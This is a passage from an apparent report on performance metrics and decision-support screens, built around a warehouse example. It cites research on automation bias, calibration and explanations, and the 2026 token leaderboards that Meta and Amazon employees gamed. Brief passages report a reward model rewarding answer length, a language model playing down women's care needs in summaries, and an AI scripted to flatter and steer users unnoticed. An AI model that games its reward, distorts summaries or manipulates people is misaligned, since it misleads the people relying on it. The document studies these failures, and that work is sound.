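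*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional variant as the easiest to correct, because a statistician can discount an extreme score according to how unreliable it is. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, since the metric seems to work until people push it beyond the range anyone has observed.

The causal variant also occurs in software that nobody is trying to deceive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models trained to rate other AI models' answers, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long and good, so the rating model may learn to favour length. Selecting the answers it rates highest then produces longer answers that are no better. A company can check for this before it sets a target by raising the proxy in a few randomly chosen teams and seeing whether the goal improves too.

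In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Long tails favour the strong law. For example, if item sizes and luck shift a picker's rate by a few per cent, the top of the ranking is just a poor guide, but if someone can scan hundreds of items without moving them, the people at the top may be those doing the least work.

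### The token leaderboards of 2026

In 2026, employees at two large technology companies gamed counts of how many AI tokens they used. Tokens are the fragments of text, around four characters long, that a language model reads and writes. Token counts have almost no natural limit, because a program can use tokens all night without anyone at the keyboard.

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude model. It ranked the 250 heaviest AI users and gave out badges such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard", according to People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees, then shuts it down*. Employees used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the leader alone used 281 billion. 虎嗅网's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026) estimates that the leader's tokens would have cost about $1.4 million at a list price of $5 per million, though Meta's actual bill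 is not public. Clubic's *Chez Meta, les employés préféraient l'IA d'un concurrent* reports that some employees left AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, idling for hours to climb the ranking.

The leaderboard was unofficial, but employees had reason to think usage mattered. According to Digital Trends' *Meta is changing how it judges employees after an unusual AI experiment*, Meta had told them that "AI-driven impact" would count in their evaluations, and its performance system tracked token use along with hundreds of other metrics. Roytburg (2026) reports in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, publicly praised an engineer who spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and became five to ten times as productive. That productivity figure is a manager's estimate for one unusually good engineer, so it is weak evidence of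 what would happen if everyone else spent as much.

Meta closed the leaderboard two days after the press revealed it. It said it did so because people had shared the data outside the company, and it did not mention gaming. According to 龙, in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, Meta executives told engineers in September that managers would not judge their impact by token counts or AI dashboards, and should look at the quality, speed and difficulty of the work. By then AI agents were assisting with 93% of code changes, so a measure of adoption could hardly have distinguished between engineers. A Meta spokesperson told *Wired* that the company had always evaluated people on their contributions.

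Employees also created Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank. It scored people's activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers, when Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that some workers gave agents pointless tasks to improve their rank, which increased Amazon's computing costs. Officially, the numbers played no part in performance reviews, but The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* quotes an employee who told the *Financial Times* that "Managers are looking at it".

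Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", and the company withdrew KiroRank. A spokesperson called KiroRank an informal dashboard that "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake", according to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*. Amazon now tracks what it calls normalised deployments, which are meant to capture regular use of AI to write useful code.

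The accounts of gaming come largely from unnamed employees, and none includes a figure for how many tokens people wasted, so they show that gaming happened but not how common it was. The Amazon case also suggests that a promise not to use a number in reviews offers limited protection against gaming. If workers believe their managers look at a ranking, they may try to raise their place in it despite that promise.

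In an October memo to its software engineers, Amazon called usage metrics such as token use and the number of code changes "deeply flawed", but defended using them with care when engineers think about their careers and their organisation's performance. Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that the company justifies this by saying the metrics have correlated well with the results it cares about, which take longer to appear and are hard to isolate.

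A correlation like that is weak support for a target. Strong teams may simply have adopted AI sooner, in which case pressing a weak team to use more tokens would raise only the token count. The memo's instructions to managers are better than its defence of the metrics. It instructs them to find out why the teams with the lowest adoption are not using AI effectively, and whether the teams with the highest adoption are delivering correspondingly more. Engineers who find that AI does not help their work should document the reasons, which the memo treats as good judgement. Managers can then use the metric to decide what to investigate, and engineers can respond with evidence that it is misleading. But according to Tilo, the memo does not settle whether the numbers also count in formal reviews or promotions, so engineers may respond to them as they did to the leaderboard.

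### Luck that looks like performance

Suppose nobody games the list, all 1,000 pickers are equally good, and only luck separates them: a blocked aisle, a run of heavy orders, a slow trolley. Suppose too that one week's luck has no bearing on the next. Each picker then has a 5% chance of being among the lowest fifty in any week, and the chance of staying off the list all year is

0.95⁵² ≈ 0.07

so 93% of pickers appear on it at least once. The chances of appearing exactly zero, one and two times are about 0.07, 0.19 and 0.26. Subtracting them from 1 gives about 49% who appear at least three times.

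| Appearances on the list in 52 weeks | Pickers out of 1,000, by luck alone |
|---|---|
| At least one | 931 |
| At least three | 485 |
| At least five | 117 |
| At least eight | 4 |

A company that issued a final warning after three appearances would give one to nearly half of a workforce with no weak pickers. If 40 people appeared eight times or more, this kind of luck could not explain it, but the cause might still be something other than the pickers. Someone the company assigns to the worst aisle for six months has bad luck every week and will look like a consistently poor worker.

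Real pickers do differ in skill, so the company needs to know how much of the variation in rates comes from skill. Let A be the standard deviation of pickers' skill, L the standard deviation of weekly luck, and n the number of weeks in the average. The share due to skill, called reliability, is

A² ÷ (A² + L²/n)

Suppose the average rate is 100 items an hour, A is 6 and L is 8. One week's rate then has a reliability of 0.36, a four-week average 0.69, and a thirteen-week average 0.88. If rates follow a bell curve, the cut-off for the lowest 5% in a single week is about 84 items an hour. For a picker who scores 84, the best estimate of their usual rate is about 94, because only 36% of the 16-item shortfall is likely to persist. Discounting the shortfall in this way corrects for the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The company can estimate reliability by correlating pickers' rates in one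 week with their rates in another, as long as the pickers changed aisles between the two.

Averaging over more years reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Schochet and Chiang (2010), in *Error Rates in Measuring Teacher and School Performance Based on Student Test Score Gains*, estimated that a system comparing teachers with the average would have error rates of about 35% with one year of pupils' results and still about 25% with three.

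Luck can also make warnings look effective. With the same figures, the fifty pickers on the list average about 79 items an hour, and would average about 93 the following week even if nobody spoke to them. A manager who warned all fifty would see a rise of 14 items an hour and could easily credit the warnings. To find out whether warnings work, the company would have to warn only a random half of the list and compare the two halves.

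### Missing records

Software can easily count time when a scanner is offline as time when the worker is idle. If a picker works 40 hours at 100 items an hour but the scanner is offline for 14 of them, the software receives only 2,600 scans. Dividing these by 40 hours gives a rate of 65, far below the cut-off, while dividing them by the 26 hours when the scanner worked gives the picker's actual rate of 100.

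Leaving out the missing hours is better, but it can mislead too. Scanners may lose their connection mainly in the cold store, where everyone is slow, which would make the pickers there look faster than they are. A picker might also learn to switch the device off during a slow spell. The safest rule is not to calculate a rate when more than, say, a tenth of the hours are missing, and to keep that picker off the list while someone finds out what happened. The company can check for a problem by comparing the proportion of pickers it flags among those with complete records and among those with gaps.

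When Australia's Robodebt scheme lacked a person's fortnightly earnings, it divided their annual income evenly across the year, which created debts. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first six months and then claimed benefits while out of work would seem to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. Absence can cause a similar error in performance data. According to 虎嗅网, 26 former Meta employees allege in a lawsuit that the company kept counting their AI use while they were on sick or maternity leave.

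### Decisions that produce their own evidence

Errors in a metric can become harder to see once people act on it, because their actions determine what the organisation records next. Suppose one picker in ten skips safety checks, whatever their speed, and managers watch only the 50 pickers listed as slow. They will catch about five and miss the 95 or so among the other 950. The company's records will then show that every picker caught skipping checks was also slow, and someone may propose using items per hour to measure safety.

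Police records can have the same defect. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied a published crime-prediction algorithm to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods with many Black and low-income residents. The algorithm would have directed police towards Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac also simulated extra patrols causing police to record more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm then predicted even more crime in those places, although the underlying behaviour had not changed.

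Work assignments can also create a feedback loop. If shift managers give the best routes to fast pickers and the distant aisles to those on the list, a picker's bad week lowers their rate the next week, which appears to confirm the first low rate. If the picker is dismissed, no one can observe how they would have performed later, just as no one can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved on bail.

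More data from the same process will not correct the error, so the company needs some observations that do not depend on the metric. It could have managers observe 25 randomly chosen pickers every week, using the same checklist and watching them as closely as they watch the pickers on the list. It could also assign routes at random for part of the year. If skipped checks are as common in the random group as among flagged pickers, the list directed managers' attention without identifying the pickers who were more likely to skip checks.

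### Metrics and what people value

None of these faults changes what people want. Someone who runs an idle agent to become a "Token Legend" presumably knows that the tokens are worthless. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is concerned with people who forget this. According to an article in DT Next, he argues in his book *The Score* that what institutions measure comes to shape what their members want. Organisations standardise a value to compare many different things, which strips out whatever made each case distinctive. In earlier work, Nguyen called the result value capture, in which people start with rich and varied values, meet a simple, usually numerical version of them, and let it take over.

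In the warehouse, a new manager may think at first that a good picker is quick, careful and helpful to newcomers. After two years of Friday lists, they may sincerely think that a good picker is one with a high rate. Keeping managers in charge of the decision would not help much then, because they would apply the same standard as the software even with the list hidden. This is a philosophical argument supported by examples, and it does not establish how often the change occurs or how long it takes. The company can check for the change by asking managers to describe good work in their own words before it introduces the metric and again each year, and seeing whether they stop mentioning care and helpfulness.

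The usual reply is that judgement without measurement has hidden much bias and favouritism. A manager who judges by a general sense of who works hard can reward friends for years, and no one will have the figures to object. *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students in gifted education* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) provides good evidence of how much unmeasured judgement can miss. A large school district in Florida had relied mainly on teachers and parents to nominate children for its gifted programme. It then gave every second-grade pupil a short test and sent the high scorers for a full assessment. The standard for entry stayed the same, but many more poor, Black and Hispanic children got in, because the screening found qualified children whom teachers and parents had overlooked.

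The reply refutes any general preference for unmeasured judgement, but it does not show that a number should settle individual cases. The Florida test only decided which children a psychologist would assess. Nobody used it to rank the children against each other every week or to punish those at the bottom, and this difference from the warehouse's list matters for Nguyen's argument.

The company can address the complaint about favouritism more directly by measuring shift managers' decisions than by ranking the workers. It can record how often each manager warns pickers with similar full records, broken down by group, and ask for an explanation where the differences are large. Managers could game that number too, by warning a few more people from whichever group they had favoured, so the company should treat a large difference as a reason to read the files and should not offer a bonus for closing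 it.

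## What to show the decision-maker

A company that has chosen its metric carefully must still decide how much of it to show the manager and in what form. The same week of a picker's work can appear as a page of scans, a single number or a warning letter ready to send.

### From raw evidence to a preselected action

The displays in the table run from the one that leaves managers the most work to the one that leaves them the least.

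| Display | In the warehouse | In its favour | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence | Scans, hours, fault log, order weights | The manager can notice what the software missed | Reading fifty full records takes nearly seventeen hours a week |
| Score | 83 items an hour | It is compact and keeps small differences small | It looks more exact than it is |
| Category | "Low performer" | It is quick to read and easy to attach a rule to | It turns a tiny difference into a difference in kind |
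| Ranked list | 957th of 1,000 | It directs scarce time to extreme cases | Someone always comes last, however good the group |
| Recommendation | "Issue a warning" | It helps most where the software is more accurate than the manager | The manager has an answer to accept before looking at the evidence |
| Preselected action | A letter that goes out unless the manager cancels it | It saves effort when cases are alike and errors are easy to undo | The company punishes the picker if the manager does nothing |

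A designer should start at the top of the table and move down only if tests show that managers decide better with the next display. Each step down removes something the manager could have used to notice an error. The best field evidence also supports a fairly modest display. In Grimon and Mills's trial, a score shown without a recommendation helped child-protection teams.

### Two pickers on either side of the line

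Suppose the cut-off for the lowest 5% falls at 83.5 items an hour this week. One picker averages 83.4 and another 83.7. The manager sees the first name in red with a proposed warning, and doesn't see the second name at all.

Given the earlier figures for skill and weekly luck, the best estimates of the two pickers' usual rates are 94.0 and 94.1 items an hour. The chance that the flagged picker is really the slower of the two is about 51%. Someone who sees only the label can't tell how close the two scores were or how unreliable each one was.

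The choice of model adds uncertainty, because two equally accurate models can score the same person differently. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models to predict who would be admitted to a selective American university. They used the same method for both but trained one on a single year of applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

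Lee and colleagues then ran a field experiment that randomly showed admissions officers one of two models' scores for each applicant. The experiment tested whether arbitrary differences between models affect decisions. It cannot show whether displaying uncertainty would help, because the officers never saw both scores, a range or any other sign of uncertainty.

The models' scores differed for 14,305 applicants, by about two points on average. Showing the higher score raised these applicants' chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33, p = 0.21), which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. But the data could not rule out an effect of up to about one percentage point, which would matter to applicants when only 5.44% got in.

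Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the officers ignored the score or used it without caring about small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications to read early, and no cut-off admitted or rejected anyone. In Kentucky bail hearings, where the legislature attached a recommendation to a cut-off, many decisions near it changed. Bail hearings and college admissions differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it favours showing a score without a rule attached.

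A recommendation does not guarantee equal treatment. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier version of Albright's study, which found that Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

### Calibration, confidence and ranges

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. Of the cases it rates at 70%, about 70% should turn out as predicted. The warehouse company can test this by grouping past cases by stated probability and having supervisors read a sample from each group in full.

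Calibration alone doesn't help a manager find the errors. If 38 of the 50 flagged pickers deserve a warning, software that puts 76% beside every name is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show the manager whose file to read most carefully. To do that, the system's confidence has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) calls this metacognitive sensitivity and measures it with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't help tell them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

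Suppose two systems are each right in 76 of 100 cases, and a manager is right in 70% of cases without help. One system reports 76% confidence every time, so the manager's best option is to always follow it and get 76 right. The other reports 90% confidence in 60 cases and 55% in the other 40, and is right that often in each group. The manager can follow it in the 60 cases, getting 54 right, and decide the other 40 alone, getting 28 right, for a total of 82. That total assumes the manager is still right 70% of the time in the 40 cases where the system is less accurate, which the company would have to check.

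Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people, who watched three-second animations and judged which of four colours had the most dots. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own. Each worked with one of five AIs.

| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
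| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

Four of the AIs were equally accurate, but people did better when the AI's confidence tracked its errors more closely. The fifth was no more accurate than the people it advised, yet it helped them as much as the best of the other four. A company comparing two products should therefore ask both how often each one is right and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

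The benefit would probably be smaller in a warehouse. Participants learned the correct answer after every animation, so they could work out how much to trust the AI's confidence, while a manager may never learn which warnings were correct. Few products will also match the near-perfect AUC of 0.99.

For a rate such as items per hour, a range can show the uncertainty. With the bell curve and the symbols of the previous section, where A is the standard deviation of pickers' skill, an 80% range for a picker's usual rate is

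best estimate ± 1.28 × A × √(1 − reliability)

A picker who scores 84 in one week has a best estimate of 94 and a range of about 88 to 100, which includes the warehouse average. The range narrows with more weeks of data. For a picker who averages 90, one week gives a range of 90 to 103, and thirteen weeks give 89 to 94.

The screen should show this range as a bar against the spread of all pickers' rates, with the number of weeks beside it. About 80% of the ranges should contain the picker's usual rate. The company can check this roughly against later averages. But the formula accounts only for ordinary week-to-week chance, so a narrow range doesn't prove the rate is fair.

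Showing a numerical range is unlikely to make people stop trusting a figure, though designers sometimes leave ranges out because they fear it will. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found only a small loss of trust, mostly when they expressed the uncertainty in words. A numerical range is therefore safer than a vague note that the figure "may be inaccurate".

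### Explanations that people can check

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Designers often add explanations hoping people will recognise bad advice by its bad reasons. The study used three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase that gain.

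In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that whether explanations reduce overreliance depends on how much effort they take to check. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

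On the largest mazes, which were slow to solve alone, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when they saw a highlighted route, which was quick to follow. Seeing the route made no difference on the small and medium mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help on the medium ones too. In the other studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow or when a correct answer earned them more money.

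Explanations were unusually likely to help in the mazes because every error was visible, whereas a real system can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Designers can still use the result to test whether an explanation lets the manager confirm or reject the advice faster than working through the whole file would. "Few scans on Tuesday afternoon", with a link to that afternoon's fault log, passes this test, but a chart of how much each of thirty variables contributed to the score fails because the manager has nothing to compare it with.

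The 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002), but this doesn't settle whether explanations help people judge an AI's advice. Where an AI is better than the people it advises, anything that makes them accept its advice more often will improve their results, even if they check nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar link with synergy, which requires people and AI together to outperform either alone. Blind acceptance could at best equal the AI's own performance.

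### Withholding a recommendation in doubtful cases

A system can also abstain, giving no recommendation in some cases. The simplest rule is to abstain whenever the system's confidence is lower than the accuracy of a manager working alone. In the earlier example, the system would abstain in the 40 cases where it was 55% confident.

Withholding advice on some questions can also change how people treat the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions with an AI's help. Some participants had an AI that advised every time. The others learned that theirs advised selectively, and it gave no advice on two of the middle questions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two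 questions, where both groups got advice.

The results depended on how people rated their own financial skill. Among the 30% who rated themselves highest, acceptance was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% after abstentions. Among everyone else, it was 73.4% with constant advice and 68.1% after abstentions, a drop that was not statistically significant by itself.

Self-rated experts who experienced abstentions mostly kept their interest in the advice rather than gaining more. When their own first answer was wrong, their acceptance of the advice went from 60.6% to 67.2% over the session, while acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% in the group that received constant advice. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to a lighter mental burden, but they estimate that it accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the increase, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

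The experiment doesn't show whether abstention would help managers. All of the AI's advice was sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. If some of the advice had been wrong, being more receptive might have led people to accept more errors. The AI also abstained on random questions rather than doubtful ones. A company has good reason to have its software abstain where tests show that it does badly, but it shouldn't do so just to make managers more receptive.

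When the software abstains, the screen should give the reason. If the space is left blank, managers may assume that the software found no problem with the picker, or that the program has a fault. Managers also need more time for these cases, because the software abstains on the hard ones.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes leaving out the recommendation more often. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering, then gives evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise. Most decision-support systems resemble Bluster, and Miller thinks people who receive one answer tend to fixate on it. A system modelled on Prudence would show the evidence on each option and leave the conclusion to the person.

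One way to build such a display is to calculate the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a fact supports one possibility over the others:

weight of evidence = log(probability of the fact if the possibility is true ÷ probability of the fact if it is false)

A positive weight supports the possibility and a negative weight counts against it. In the earlier example, 12 of the 50 flagged pickers had done nothing wrong. Eight of those 12 had scanner faults, compared with two of the other 38. A fault is therefore (8 ÷ 12) ÷ (2 ÷ 38), or about 12.7, times as common among pickers who don't deserve a warning, which gives a weight of about +2.5 (the natural logarithm of 12.7) in favour of dropping the case. Before anyone looks at the log, the odds that a flagged picker had done nothing wrong are 12 to 38. If the log shows a fault, multiplying those odds by 12.7 gives 4 to 1. A manager only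 needs to see "Strong evidence against a warning" and a link to the log, not the logarithm.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared this display with two others. Members of the public judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence on all three prices but no answer. The group that saw evidence on every price made better decisions and followed fewer wrong predictions than the group that saw the AI's answer, though it also rejected slightly more correct ones.

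*Towards the New XAI* also reports that people who saw evidence on every price relied more on the screen than on their own background knowledge. That may be fine for members of the public pricing houses, but it would be a loss in the warehouse, where the best reason to involve a manager is that they may know something the software doesn't.

A separate test, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), found that participants did not make better decisions when shown evidence for and against, and that they engaged with it only superficially. There is now one test in favour, co-written by the man who proposed the idea, and one against, so a company should try the display on its own cases before relying on it.

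Miller recommends it only for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore the options. Fifty possible warnings a week may be too many for this approach, but it suits a decision about dismissal well.

### Summaries written by language models

A manager with no time to read fifty files may instead get a one-paragraph summary of each from a language model. The summary can look like raw evidence, but the model has already selected what the manager will read. The manager can catch a false sentence by checking it against the file, but has no reason to look for a fact that the summary leaves out.

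In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the care records of 617 older people in London and created versions that differed only in the person's gender. Summaries by Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Both models date from 2024, so the result doesn't show how biased current models are. To detect this kind of bias, a company has to compare many summaries, because each one might look reasonable alone.

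Models can also drop qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* that models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to state a conclusion more broadly than the original did. A model summarizing a personnel file could shorten "slow during two weeks in the cold store" to "slow".

Careful reading may not be enough protection. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with an AI scripted to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Participants could flag manipulative replies, but 80% flagged none. Warnings at the moment of steering reduced the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. The manipulation was deliberate, so these figures don't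 apply to ordinary summaries, but they suggest that people are poor at noticing when fluent text is steering them.

A safer summary links every sentence to the record behind it, answers the same questions for every picker, and includes the picker's own statement in full. For a random sample of cases, the company can also give one manager the summary and another the whole file. If the two managers often reach different decisions, the company should find out what the summaries omitted.

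### Numbers beside words

People give extra weight to whatever appears as a number. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments in which people chose between options that each had a different advantage, such as one employee more likely to be promoted and another more likely to stay. The researchers randomly varied which quality appeared as a number and which appeared in words or as a picture. People were more likely to choose the option that was better on the numerical quality, whichever quality that was. The researchers attribute this partly to numbers being easier to compare.

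Showing "83 items an hour" next to "often helps new colleagues" on the warehouse screen would therefore give speed extra weight that nobody chose to give it. Inventing a helpfulness score would make the formats match, but it would also create another number for people to game. It is better to describe both in words, with the rate given as something like "probably somewhat below average", and to put the figures and range one click away.

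### A specification for the warehouse screen

| Part of the screen | Specification |
|---|---|
| Order of cases | Random, with no ranks or colours. Ten unflagged pickers appear among the fifty, with nothing to distinguish them |
| First view | Hours worked, scanner faults, blocked aisles, order weights and the picker's own comments in full |
| Rate | A description in words and a bar showing the 80% range over thirteen weeks, with figures one click away. No rate for a week with more than a tenth of the hours missing |
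| Evidence | Facts for and against a warning, all in words, each linked to its record |
| Recommendation | Hidden until the manager has recorded a view, and available only for kinds of case where the software has outperformed managers. Its track record appears beside it |
| Abstention | A stated reason, such as "No recommendation: scanner offline for 14 of 40 hours" |
| Summary | Only for long files, labelled as written by a language model, with a link from each sentence to its source |
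| Decision | "Warn" and "drop" as buttons of equal size, neither preselected, with the same number of steps and a written reason for each |

The screen should show the system's track record on similar cases in plain numbers. Of the 40 flagged pickers without a scanner fault in the earlier example, 36 deserved a warning, so the screen could read "Supervisors who read the full records agreed with a warning in 36 of 40 similar cases". The manager then has reason to take the recommendation seriously, but can also see that about one in ten is wrong.

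The ten unflagged pickers add more than three hours of work a week, at twenty minutes each. In return, managers see some of the people the software misses, and they can no longer assume that the software flagged everyone on the screen. They will still know that most of the names came from the list, so a name on the screen still suggests a flag, but less strongly.

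## Getting an independent judgement before the recommendation

The warehouse screen hides its recommendation until the manager has recorded their own judgement. This takes time and managers may dislike it, so the company needs to know what goes wrong when people see the recommendation first, and how much hiding it helps.

### How automation bias develops

If the first thing a manager sees in a picker's file is "Issue a warning", the manager starts from a warning and asks whether anything rules it out, instead of asking what the week's records show. Psychologists call this anchoring. People move away from a starting point, but usually not far enough.

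*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the walls of blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan with and without an AI's markings. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the markings and 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both with and without them. With so few readings, the evidence for a difference between the groups is tentative.

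The anchor also narrows the search for evidence. A manager who finds a low rate and a late start has enough to support a warning and may stop before reading the fault log. Knowing about the risk may not prevent this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

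People also put in less effort as a system proves reliable. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models this as a reasonable choice. In a simplified version, a right decision is worth 1 to the manager, and a full check always produces one but costs c in effort. If the recommendation is wrong with probability e, signing it unchecked is worth 1 − e, so the manager checks only when

e > c

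Suppose c is 0.1. If the software is wrong 25% of the time, the manager checks every case and gets every decision right. If the supplier cuts the error rate to 5%, the manager stops checking, and 5% of the decisions are wrong. Real checks miss some errors, so the difference would be smaller in practice. The manager saves the effort of checking, but the picker gets the unjust warning, so the company can't rely on managers to judge what is worth checking.

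*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers that fits this account. Across the 936 uses of generative AI they described, workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, though the survey can't show which caused the other.

After months of good results, a manager may also take the absence of a flag as evidence that nothing is wrong. The warehouse's list misses most of the pickers who deserve a warning, and nothing prompts the manager to open their files. People can avoid such errors of omission when they have other evidence. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, who also had the call to judge from, caught many scores that were too low.

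### The mammography and recruiter experiments

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how much a wrong suggestion can affect specialists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, they asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

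| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of cases, and few hospitals would buy a product with that error rate.

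Studies can also overcount automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology trainees, counted it whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion, so the count could include trainees who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

Dell'Acqua's own experiment did include people working alone. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters learned how accurate their AI was and practised on the first 12 applications.

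| | Decisions correct | Recommendations followed | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | – | 20 seconds |
| AI right in about 75% of cases | 75% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| AI right in about 85% of cases | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker AI looked harder, and clearly spent more time. The one-percentage-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Those with the weaker AI also scored better on a ten-point scale that counted confidence as well as accuracy, but that difference was only at the edge of statistical significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

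Dell'Acqua concludes that a company may get better results from a less accurate AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, responds that the recruiters with the better AI would have reached 85% accuracy if they had always followed it. He also notes that Dell'Acqua's instructions described the better AI more favourably, saying it had made "a few" mistakes rather than "some", so the wording may have changed how carefully the recruiters looked. If it did, a company could buy the better AI and describe it less favourably.

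### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing step makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 online participants. Participants saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI named the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

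Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. With forcing, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

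Forcing undid just under half of the damage from wrong suggestions, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, forcing lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. People who are more willing to reject bad advice also reject some good advice. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one. The warehouse would be such a case if an unjust warning were three times as bad as a missed one.

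The benefit also varied between participants. Buçinca and colleagues divided them by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the upper half, forcing cut agreement with wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance.

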